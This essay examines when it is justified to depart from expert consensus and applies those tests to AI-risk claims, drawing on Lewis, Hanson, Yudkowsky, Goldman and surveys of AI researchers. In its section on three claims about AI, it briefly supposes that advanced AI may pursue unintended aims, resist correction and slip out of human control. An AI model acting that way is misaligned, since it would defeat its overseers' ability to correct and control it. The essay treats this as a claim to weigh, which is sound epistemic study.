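# When Is It Justified to Depart from Expert Consensus? The Proposed Tests and How AI-Risk Claims Score on Them

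## What counts as departing from the experts, and why deference is the default

Most people take most of their beliefs about medicine, climate or economics from experts, because nobody has time to work through the evidence on more than a handful of questions. Expert consensus, the view shared by most of the people who know a subject best, is usually a better guide than an outsider's own judgment. But it has sometimes been wrong, and occasionally an outsider has spotted the error first. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people should form beliefs in light of what others believe, have long argued about how far someone should change their mind when people well placed to judge disagree with them. A looser group of bloggers, economists and researchers, many of them interested in the risks of advanced AI, has debated the more practical question of when a person who is not among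 the best-placed judges can reasonably think those judges are mistaken.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with a family example. Suppose your mother has decided that Google's share price is about to crash, and plans to start a day-trading career tomorrow by shorting it, which means betting that the price will fall. You could argue with her about Google. You could also point out that a hedge fund with more data and better computers is on the other side of her trade, that most day traders make little money, and that her husband, her daughter and the grandparents all think it is a terrible idea. With these replies, you would be treating her as one of many people making similar judgments and considering how such people tend to do, without assessing whether Google is overvalued.

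### Modesty, departure and the contrarian

Modesty is the policy of letting the views of people who are equally or better placed to judge largely settle what you believe. Almost everyone practises some of it. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday will start to doubt it if they see every neighbour's bin on the pavement on Tuesday. Lewis defends a much stronger version, in which your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally well placed person, and for next to nothing against people who are much better placed.

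A departure is a belief that differs from what the relevant experts' views, taken alone, would support. Beliefs come in degrees, so departures do too. If the experts put a 5% chance on some event, a person who puts it at 50% has departed from them, and so has a person who dismisses the event as impossible. If the experts are evenly split, being firmly confident that either side is right is a departure, even though many experts share the conclusion. "Contrarian" is a narrower term for a person or claim at odds with the experts' prevailing view. When no view prevails, no one can be contrarian, but a person can still depart from the experts by being more confident than their disagreement allows.

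Luke Muehlhauser, who used his own pessimism about AI as a test case in *Is my view contrarian?*, said he had no concise definition of a contrarian view and doubted that finding one would help much. He distinguished contrarian beliefs about the world from contrarian values. He saw his commitment to effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) as mostly an unusual value judgment, and expertise in a factual subject gives nobody special authority over values. Muehlhauser also passed on a rough guide from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who preferred to look for worrying patterns. Karnofsky worried if most people who had studied a question more than he had, and who generally thought the way he did, believed he was wrong, but he worried less if his critics worked inside a system that looked dysfunctional and had a bad record.

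### The case for strong modesty

Lewis builds his argument on an example in which Adam and Beatrice look at a tree. They are epistemic peers, meaning they are equal in every respect that bears on getting the answer right. After they have told each other everything they consider relevant, Adam still gives a probability of 0.8 that the tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees, but he knows both estimates and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to lean either way, so he says 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards Adam or always towards Beatrice.

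Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows about their relative reliability. The shape of the leaves may persuade Adam but not Beatrice. Adam should think it equally likely that he or Beatrice is the one missing something, and so should Beatrice. Both should therefore move to 0.6. According to this symmetry argument, the right degree of belief, given the same information, cannot depend on who holds it.

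Lewis argues that Adam can do better by adopting the average without setting aside what he knows about leaves, because his figure of 0.8 already reflects the leaves and everything else he noticed. If he then moves the average back towards his own view because of the leaves, he counts them twice. Adam and Beatrice can also lose money between them if they keep their different numbers. Oliver can buy from Beatrice, for 50 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, and sell it to Adam for 70. Each of them thinks the deal is good, and Oliver keeps 20 pence whatever the tree turns out to be.

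Lewis concedes that splitting the difference is only an approximation, and he gives an example, credited to Hal Finney, in which it fails. Two coins are flipped. You see only the first and another person sees only the second. Both are heads, so each of you reports a probability of one half that both coins are heads, and the average is also one half. But anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so the two reports together make it certain that both coins are heads. The symmetry remains, since both people still end at the same number, but that number can lie well outside the range they started with.

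The gain from pooling grows with the number of judges. Suppose each person's guess scatters around the truth with a typical error (a standard deviation) of σ, and the errors are independent. The average of n guesses then has a typical error of σ/√n. Ten judges cut the error to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This is why laboratories repeat readings from an imprecise thermometer, and why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar beats nearly all the individual guesses.

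The formula makes two assumptions that real fields often don't fully meet. First, the guesses have to centre on the truth, because averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. Second, the errors have to be independent. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ√ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, a crowd of any size can at best halve a single judge's typical error, and ten people already reduce it by about 43%. A field whose members trained in the same few departments and read the same papers may be no more accurate than a much smaller group of independent judges. Lewis makes a similar concession about belief in God, which most people share but did not all reach independently.

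Experts are not the outsider's peers, so moving only to the midpoint between the two views is also wrong. Lewis writes that if your brain is a sundial and theirs is an atomic clock, your reading adds practically nothing once you have theirs, and you should adopt their view entirely. His rule is to find the expert class, the group whose knowledge best fits the question, and believe the answer its members converge on. If they don't converge, you should hold no answer with much confidence. The rule applies whatever you think of the arguments yourself.

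An obvious objection to modesty is that mavericks have often been right, and that a modest person would have been slow to recognise the horror of slavery while respectable opinion accepted it. Lewis grants both points but answers that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right, so modesty wins more often than it loses. He gives no count, and the proportion must vary a great deal by field and by how one picks the mavericks. Still, it is hard to believe that a count would contradict him overall, given how many people have claimed to refute Einstein.

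A more awkward objection is that modesty seems to undermine itself. Only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement hold views like Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. Lewis replies that rival theories have similar problems when applied to themselves. He settles for being modest about everything except modesty, an exception he calls inelegant. The objection hardly matters in practice, since one can start from deference without holding that strong modesty is true of every question.

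### What an honest contrarian owes the rest of us

Robin Hanson, an economist who holds many unpopular views himself, asks for less than Lewis does. In *Contrarian Excuses*, he lets contrarians keep their opinions but says they should admit that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that a neutral outsider should therefore give most of them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. A contrarian who expects more credence than this has to point to "strong outside indicators", meaning signs that outsiders can see and that correlate with contrarians being right more often than usual.

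A hypothetical example shows how demanding the rule is. If one in twenty contrarian claims of a certain kind proves correct, the odds that such a claim is correct are 1 to 19. A sign that is four times as common among correct claims as among mistaken ones raises those odds to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. That is ample reason to investigate the claim, but an outsider should still expect it to be false. For the odds to be even, the sign would have to be nineteen times as common among correct claims as among mistaken ones.

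Hanson wrote the piece after an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and much of it lists things that don't indicate whether a contrarian is right. People laughed at Galileo, but they have also laughed at many people who were wrong. Advocates of an odd theory usually write more about it than its critics do, as we would expect whether or not the theory is true. Debunking arguments (arguments that the experts hold their view for reasons unconnected with its truth) usually begin by listing the experts' biases, but this achieves little while the contrarian's own biases go unexamined. A mistaken contrarian can offer any of these excuses as easily as a correct one, so they shouldn't change our estimate of how likely the contrarian is to be right.

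In a later post, *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson described the default in terms of where a person's opinion falls among other people's. He claimed that, over many topics, estimates of a quantity such as the chance of rain tomorrow are most accurate at the median and less accurate towards both ends. Someone at either end therefore needs "some unusual feature" of themselves or their situation to explain why they know more than the rest. Hanson cites no data for this pattern, though the reasoning about sweets in a jar would lead one to expect it. It also has the same weakness as that reasoning, because in a field with a shared bias the most accurate person is some way from the median.

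### Judging institutions one at a time

Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks a general policy of deference is a mistake. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he proposes asking how competent a particular institution is at a particular task, and how well you have done against it before. A doctor may know far more than you about one complaint but miss something about the next that you could find in a few evenings of reading. He therefore recommends judging each case, acting on your estimate, and checking the result whenever you can, to improve the next estimate. As Hanson notes in his review, *Why Be Contrarian?*, Yudkowsky regards competitive financial markets as the most adequate institution we have, and thinks it slightly mad to expect to be much more accurate than the market price. He and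 Lewis would therefore both advise against shorting Google.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about the symmetry argument. Lewis stipulates that Adam and Beatrice are peers, but real people have to work out who their peers are. Yudkowsky objects that modesty requires them to ignore most of the evidence about this, including how they reason and how well their reasoning has worked in the past. He compares this to dreaming. Sleepers mostly don't realise that they are asleep. If you considered only your belief that you are awake and how often people believe this while dreaming, you would have to allow something like a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. You don't, because you have other evidence that you are awake, and you can use it even though a sleeper fails to use such evidence. The comparison shows that you need not treat yourself as a random member of everyone who feels as you do.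 But it is less reassuring about judgment than about wakefulness, since people with poor judgment can usually give detailed reasons for thinking their judgment is good.

Yudkowsky estimates how often someone can expect to depart successfully from the experts, for three sizes of departure. The largest is a substantial improvement on what civilization knows, after years of work, and he expects between zero and two of these in a lifetime. The middle size is combining existing contrarian ideas into something that beats the best standard option for that person alone. He thinks a person might do this about once a year, after a few weeks of research and a good deal of testing, without having to persuade anyone else to adopt the result. The smallest is choosing a side in a dispute that experts are already having. He thinks this can happen many times, provided the person can follow the arguments reasonably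 well and there are strong outside cues about which side to trust.

Hanson's review helps explain why the middle size is plausible. Experts inside institutions have their own goals and are rarely paid to solve your problem. Satellite navigation can give better routes than official road signs because the people who put up the signs often want to placate residents who dislike through traffic. Investment advisers recommend active trading too often, and a saver can buy an index fund instead. Hanson thinks few would quarrel with the largest size as Yudkowsky states it, but he doubts that readers can do the smallest reliably.

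The two camps are closer than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky expects nearly everyone to fail nearly always at improving on a field's knowledge, and Lewis accepts that experts go wrong. They disagree largely over the factual questions of how often expert bodies fail and whether an outsider can identify those failures in advance. Until someone shows that outsiders can do this, deference is the sensible default, and anyone who departs from it should have reasons that others can check.

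The proposed tests are ways to find such reasons, and they have a natural order. You first separate your impression (what the arguments and evidence alone would lead you to believe) from the belief you act on. Then you find the relevant experts, if there are any, and check whether they have examined the question. Next you need to explain why they are wrong and you are not, and why nobody who noticed the error stood to gain by correcting it. You then test your own judgment against results that come quickly and can be checked, limit how much of the field you reject, and weigh any record you have of beating experts. Finally, you predict where expert opinion will move and combine the results into a degree of belief and a decision.

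### Three claims about AI

Warnings about advanced AI make a hard case for these tests, because people with excellent credentials issue them and other people with excellent credentials disagree. Public discussion tends to treat the warnings as one opinion. They contain at least three claims:

- The timing claim is that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within years rather than many decades.
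- The control claim is that such AI will tend to pursue aims its developers did not intend and will be hard to correct.
- The catastrophe claim is that the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control from AI is tens of percent, not a few percent or less.

A single sentence about AI risk can combine three claims. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He is claiming that humans could lose control of AI, that the loss could be catastrophic and irreversible, and that it could happen very soon. "Meaningful" could mean 5% or 50%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a more exact estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important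 Questions* (Irving, 2026), putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Of the three claims, the one about timing has the most survey data, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. When the question was about full automation of labour, the median answer differed by more than 69 years. Any account of when experts expect human-level AI therefore has to include the question they were asked.

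The most detailed recent figures come from a standing panel of AI experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about a demanding milestone, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Someone who is confident that such a system will exist by 2030 therefore disagrees widely with this panel.

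The same person would not stand out in some other groups. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect systems like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, within a few years. Their answers about control are harder to interpret. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, presenting the results, described respondents as very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but also described a "sizable minority" who fear a future that slips out of our hands. Both can be true if many respondents took operating outside control to mean acting without supervision, which is much weaker than the control claim.

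The catastrophe claim is also hard to define. People in the industry talk about "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of disaster from AI, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. The mean is three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. Irving's 50% is ten times the median, though he was answering a narrower question three years later. An estimate of zero also departs from the survey, in the other direction.

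The claims need separate scores because a person can accept one and reject the next. Capable AI might arrive in 2029 and follow instructions, or arrive in 2070 and be impossible to correct. A control failure might be serious but recoverable, and someone might deliberately use an obedient system to cause a catastrophe. Expert forecasts show a similar separation between timing and catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where rapid means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Assuming rapid progress therefore raises the median estimate fivefold, but even then the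 median expert considers such a catastrophe unlikely. These forecasts don't exactly match the catastrophe claim, because a tenth of humanity dying is a lower bar than extinction, and a permanent loss of control that killed few people would not count.

Another difference is that forecasters can check their predictions about AI capabilities against results every few months, but nobody will be able to check a prediction of extinction and then revise it. A good record of predicting when capabilities will arrive is therefore only limited evidence of good judgment about catastrophe, and the experts worth consulting on the two questions may be different people.

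Other surveys that people quote in these arguments measure none of the three claims. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* summarises a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI. But a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might easily name misinformation or job losses first. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a policy preference, which mixes beliefs about the world with values, as Muehlhauser warned. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% can want to stop while someone who thinks it is 30%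 wants to go on.

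## Keeping your own impression separate from the belief you act on

Anyone applying these tests to a claim should first write down two probabilities. One is your impression, which is best recorded before you look up anyone else's number. The other is your all-things-considered belief, which takes into account the arguments and evidence, what other people think, and how reliable they are. Katja Grace gives an example in *Impression track records* (2017). A friend tells you about a project she is starting, and it sounds stupid. But several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it, so you conclude that it will probably succeed. Your impression is still that the project is unpromising, but your belief, which is what you would bet on, is that it is promising.

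The idea is older than Grace's post, but for years it had no settled name. Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, complained about this in a 2008 comment. *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008) took up the complaint and added that a person's view before deferring is arguably more helpful to know than their view after deferring, whether or not you tend to go along with majorities. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a short history of the concept, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and Hanson suggested "first impression", but no name won general agreement. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* draws the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

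These writers define impressions differently. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk restricted them to evidence a person has verified themselves. Hanson pointed out that evidence reaches us through many intermediaries, and asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia would count. Under such a strict definition, hardly anyone has an impression about the age of the Earth. Grace's definition is easier to use. Under hers, other people can change your impression by changing how the question looks to you, for instance with a good argument, but not merely by disagreeing.

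One reader of *Impression track records* worried that no impression is fully independent of other people's views. An estimate of 20% may reflect years of absorbing other people's opinions on related questions, and people also shift their estimates towards what they expect the other person to say. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. But if you haven't yet moved your estimate towards other people's verdicts on this particular claim, it still gives them new information.

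### How deference can count one person twice

Lewis shows that when people report only their all-things-considered beliefs, some people's impressions can get too much weight. He returns to the tree that Adam thinks is an oak with probability 0.8 and Beatrice with probability 0.4. Charlie, an equally good judge, looks at it and also arrives at 0.4. If all three report their impressions, the average is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53. But suppose Beatrice has already averaged her impression with Adam's and reports 0.6, while Adam still reports 0.8. Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and gets 0.6. Half of Beatrice's report comes from Adam, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times and Beatrice only half a time.

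The error grows as more people join in. Suppose everyone after Charlie also has an impression of 0.4, averages it with all the earlier reports, and announces the result. Each newcomer is then averaging Adam's 0.8, their own 0.4, and a 0.6 from everyone in between, so the result stays at 0.6 however many people look at the tree.

| People who have looked at the tree | Average of their impressions | What the latest person reports |
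|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

After ten people have looked at the tree, all ten say it's probably an oak, even though nine of them thought it probably wasn't when they looked. Someone who arrives later will see the agreement, but can't recover the nine impressions without knowing who listened to whom.

Lewis and Habryka (2018) discussed this danger at an effective altruism conference. Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, warned that groups whose members rely mainly on one another's opinions are prone to information cascades, in which each person follows the people before them, as in a market panic or a stampede. He thought that very careful people could avoid the problem by working out how others had reached their opinions, but that most people who simply tried to be modest would do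 worse. Lewis complains that effective altruists have a similar problem, because they encourage one another to disagree with outside experts but agree with a few "thought leaders" of their own to a degree "approaching fawning obeisance". He gives no data to support this impression.

Impressions are also lost when people hide them. Grace points out that if your impression differs from your belief, you already suspect it is wrong, and announcing it will probably make you look worse. *Share Impressions Before Credences*, a short guide, recommends that people state their impressions first, because updating before they speak can bias the discussion.

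Lewis's rule is to publish your impression, so that others can pool it with theirs, and usually to keep your all-things-considered belief to yourself. This works well among people who intend to pool impressions. But patients and newspaper readers will often adopt an expert's number without adjusting it, so they need the expert's all-things-considered belief. If you don't know who your audience is, it is safer to give both numbers and say which is which. When you bet, invest or make plans, you should use your all-things-considered belief, whichever number you published.

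### Why a dissenter who is probably wrong can still help

Scott Sumner (2016), a monetary economist, sees himself as one small contributor to economics, whose job is to study the issues and report what he believes, knowing that others, such as Paul Krugman, will report something different. In a follow-up post, *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets* (2016), he compares this to investing. Share prices are hard to beat only because many people research companies and form opinions that don't depend on the current price. But a wise fund manager tells his mother to buy an index fund, not his own hedge fund. Sumner therefore wants economists to argue for their own theories, but says that any economist who became dictator should implement the consensus policy.

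In the comments on Econlib, a reader asked Sumner whether he would really do this as chair of the Federal Reserve if the rest of the committee were about to repeat what he considers its mistake of 2008. Sumner said he would. He would oppose letting a lone economics blogger overrule the Fed if he didn't know who the blogger was, and learning that it was him shouldn't change his answer. Another reader objected that a view you wouldn't act on is only an inclination to believe. That seems right as a point about what "belief" means, and Grace avoids the problem by using the word only for what you would bet on.

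Suppose twenty researchers each pursue a different unorthodox idea, and each idea independently has a 5% chance of being right. Each researcher should bet heavily against their own idea, yet the chance that at least one of the ideas is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty deferred to the consensus when choosing what to study, none of them would investigate these ideas.

Independent thinking also makes agreement more informative, as the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. Dellsén calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence their own, though other experts' evidence and arguments may. If three experts are each right 70% of the time, and they independently accept a claim that was as likely to be true as false, the claim is about 93% likely to be true (0.7³ divided by 0.7³ + 0.3³). If two of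 them copy the third, the figure is 70%, the same as for one expert. But the independent experts reach a unanimous verdict only 37% of the time, while the copiers always do. Dellsén accepts that a community may sometimes need agreement so quickly that it puts up with a less reliable kind.

He also offers a general proof, using Bayes's theorem. For a hypothesis H,

P(H | all accept it) = P(H) × P(all accept it | H) / P(all accept it).

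Dellsén compares two groups, matched so that each expert is as likely to accept H as their counterpart in the other group. Verdicts in the less autonomous group are more correlated, so its experts are more likely to accept H unanimously. He assumes that when H is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously. Unanimity in the less autonomous group is then weaker evidence for H, because it is more likely overall but no more likely when H is true.

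The result depends heavily on that assumption, which implies that all of the extra agreement in the less autonomous group occurs when H is false. If we assumed instead that the groups were equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result would reverse. Dellsén shows that he can relax the assumption if the difference in autonomy is large enough, and the three-expert example meets this weaker condition. Still, probability theory alone cannot establish that copying spreads mistakes more than truths. The better reason to expect this is that people who copy a verdict don't check it.

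Dissent may also prompt people to collect more evidence. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, cites a case study concluding that disagreement over how to classify *Homo floresiensis*, an early human species, led scientists to gather new evidence and re-examine their assumptions. But he doubts that this gives dissenters a good enough reason to dissent, since they could often form equally accurate beliefs by deferring. He thinks the benefit goes mainly to other people, and arises only if they might consult the dissenter. So an outsider whose verdict nobody will count doesn't make the consensus more reliable by thinking independently, though they might still find an argument that the experts have missed.

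### Working on an idea you expect to fail

Lewis doubts whether people can live like this. He suggests that few may be able to spend a career on a view they think is probably a dead end, and that the best researchers may have to be overconfident. His evidence is anecdotal, mainly that eccentric views are common among geniuses.

Dellsén's work suggests a partial answer. He borrows a distinction between believing a claim, which is hard to do at will, and accepting it, which means choosing to treat it as given in a particular context. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she suspects that her colleague is right. Jurors similarly have to disregard hearsay. But researchers may have to keep belief and acceptance apart for decades, far longer than a consultation or most trials last, and nobody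 instructs them to do it. The objection probably holds for some very original people. Lewis proposes a division of labour in which they look for new ideas and calmer people weigh them. The audience then has to treat an enthusiast's estimate as an impression, even when the enthusiast would bet on it.

### AI-risk probabilities without labels

An impression that differs from the experts' view needs little justification. You only need to have looked at the question with some care and to tell people that it is an impression. An all-things-considered belief that differs from the experts' view needs much more, because you have already taken their disagreement into account and still not moved most of the way towards them. The remaining tests apply to that belief. A researcher can spend years searching AI systems for aims their developers did not intend while thinking the control claim is probably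 false. A forecaster can publish a model in which human-level AI arrives in 2029 and still plan for retirement on the assumption that it will come much later.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave both his own impression and his all-things-considered belief in a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He thought the existential threat from AI was above 50%, but said that a figure taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows would be more like 10 to 20%. His impression is far above the mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. His all-things-considered belief is close to that mean, though still two to four times the median. The people Hinton knows may not be typical of the field, so different colleagues might have shifted his estimate by a larger or smaller amount.

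Hinton's two figures circulate separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the one above 50% as his personal estimate. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* introduces him as giving a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. People who see only one figure will misjudge how far Hinton is from his colleagues. Anyone who averages his 10–20% with the estimates of people he had already consulted will repeat Charlie's mistake of counting their views twice.

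Most published probabilities come with less information than Hinton gave. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this as his own view, which could be either an impression or an all-things-considered belief. If it is an impression, he might act on a lower number after taking into account the views of less worried researchers. If he has already taken those views into account, his impression could be well above 10%.

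Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people will take such a figure, from someone with Hubinger's job title, as an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Labels would address part of this complaint by helping readers tell one person's reading of the arguments from an attempt to sum up informed opinion, but the record of prediction would still be missing. Gold wants researchers to stop giving numbers, but that would make it harder for outsiders to see how much the researchers disagree.

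Surveys can have the same problem. If many of the 1,321 researchers behind the 2023 figures gave views they had formed after hearing from colleagues or famous scientists, the survey contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. The median of 5% could then be higher or lower than the median of their own impressions, depending on whom they had listened to.

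## Finding the relevant experts, and what follows if there are none

Before you can adjust your impression towards the experts' view, you have to decide who the experts are. For a broken wrist this is easy. It gets harder when two groups with good credentials disagree, because an outsider who could tell from the evidence which group was right would hardly need either of them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use instead:

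- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what other experts think of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can rarely check the premises of an expert's argument. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of who knows more. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that the sign mostly picks out good debaters. A well-prepared industry spokesman will answer objections better than a real climate scientist who has never learned to debate.

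Counting the experts on each side runs into the problem of copied verdicts, and Goldman gives an exact condition for when a second expert adds anything. Suppose expert X accepts a hypothesis H, and then expert Y accepts it too. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

When expert X makes a claim, expert Y's agreement is evidence for it only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement is worthless as evidence, even though Y sometimes dissents. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Y can meet the condition by running a separate experiment or by searching X's reasoning for flaws that X missed. Credentials are partly another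 form of agreement, since the people who award them confirm that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental.

Levy doubts that outsiders can tell whether a field's members meet this condition. A biologist properly relies on evolutionary theory that she has never checked, and scientists in every field similarly depend on colleagues' results. People who reject climate science call this kind of dependence groupthink. You would need to know the field well to judge how much dependence is too much.

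Experts' interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to spot, as it would be if all its researchers exaggerated the strength of their evidence to win funding.

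Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001 an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right can therefore demonstrate expertise to novices. This works only where the answers eventually become plain to everyone.

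Levy concludes that the five criteria mainly help us extend trust from sources we already trust to new ones, so they do little for someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. That seems too pessimistic about funding and past predictions, which a novice can look up without first taking a side. But it is a fair warning about judging arguments and independence as an outsider.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

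Even if you find the right group and its members agree, they may do so for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Boaz Miller proposed in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that we should infer knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The experts might instead have been lucky, or share a prejudice, or have decided to present a united front. His example of a united front is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed sharply about how much radiation was safe. They hid this partly because they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty, and partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject for themselves.

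Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. The people who agree must use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, and the group must be socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree.

The condition about shared standards and concepts rules out agreement on wording alone. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, for example, signed a consensus document with terms such as "reproductive rights", which different signatories could interpret in different ways. By contrast, physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same mathematics, so they can have a real consensus about what the theory predicts.

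The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that the case for diversity resembles the case for a controlled experiment. If the people who agree have no ideology, employer or interest in common, then none of these can explain why they agree. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, objects that different biases sometimes happen to push people the same way.

Miller also thinks Goldman asks for too much independence. Scientists who divide up the work and argue with one another depend heavily on each other, yet they often reach better conclusions than any of them would alone. Goldman's condition already allows for colleagues who check each other's reasoning, but it fits large collaborations less well, because each member has to take most of the work on trust. In those cases, the variety of the evidence is a better guide than the independence of the people.

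### When two groups claim the same question

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser says he looks for a fairly obvious and reasonably trustworthy group of experts and compares his view with theirs. If he can't find such a group, he stops trying to work out whether his view is contrarian and stays very uncertain about it.

He also discusses a fallback from Nick Beckstead, who suggests starting from what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if they wanted to be accurate and had your evidence. Beckstead picks the members by signs that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, so that you can't just choose people who impress you. The coalition would usually defer to physicists about physics, give partial weight to economists and psychologists, and less to sociologists and philosophers. This saves you from rating each field yourself, but you still have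 to guess what these people would think after seeing your evidence. You may assume it would persuade them because it persuaded you, so showing it to a few of them is a better test.

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a case in which the obvious experts are the wrong ones. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The answer depended on nuclear physics, but you needed some idea of how such a weapon might work to know that. Choosing the right experts therefore required a little of their knowledge.

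Lewis suggests two checks that need less of it. You can ask whether members of one group have talked to the other and changed their minds, or whether a third party with access to both has picked a side. He notes that the American and German governments acted as if the physicists were right. These checks work well in hindsight, but an ordinary person in 1942 could not have used either, because the work was secret.

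He also suggests dividing the question and asking each group only about the part it knows. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration that space travel required. Whether anyone could produce that acceleration was an engineering question, on which astronomers had no special knowledge. Someone who treated astronomers as the experts on the whole question would have wrongly concluded that space travel was infeasible.

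Religion raises a different difficulty. Muehlhauser cites a survey in which 72.8% of philosophers were atheists and 14.6% were theists. But among philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments about God, most are theists. This could be because the arguments for God's existence become more convincing the longer one studies them, or because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

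People's choice of specialism can by itself make a view much more common among specialists than in the field as a whole. In a made-up example, 300 of 2,000 philosophers are theists, and one in ten theists specialises in philosophy of religion, compared with one in a hundred of the other philosophers. The specialism then has 30 theists and 17 others. Theists make up nearly two thirds of it but only 15% of all philosophers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

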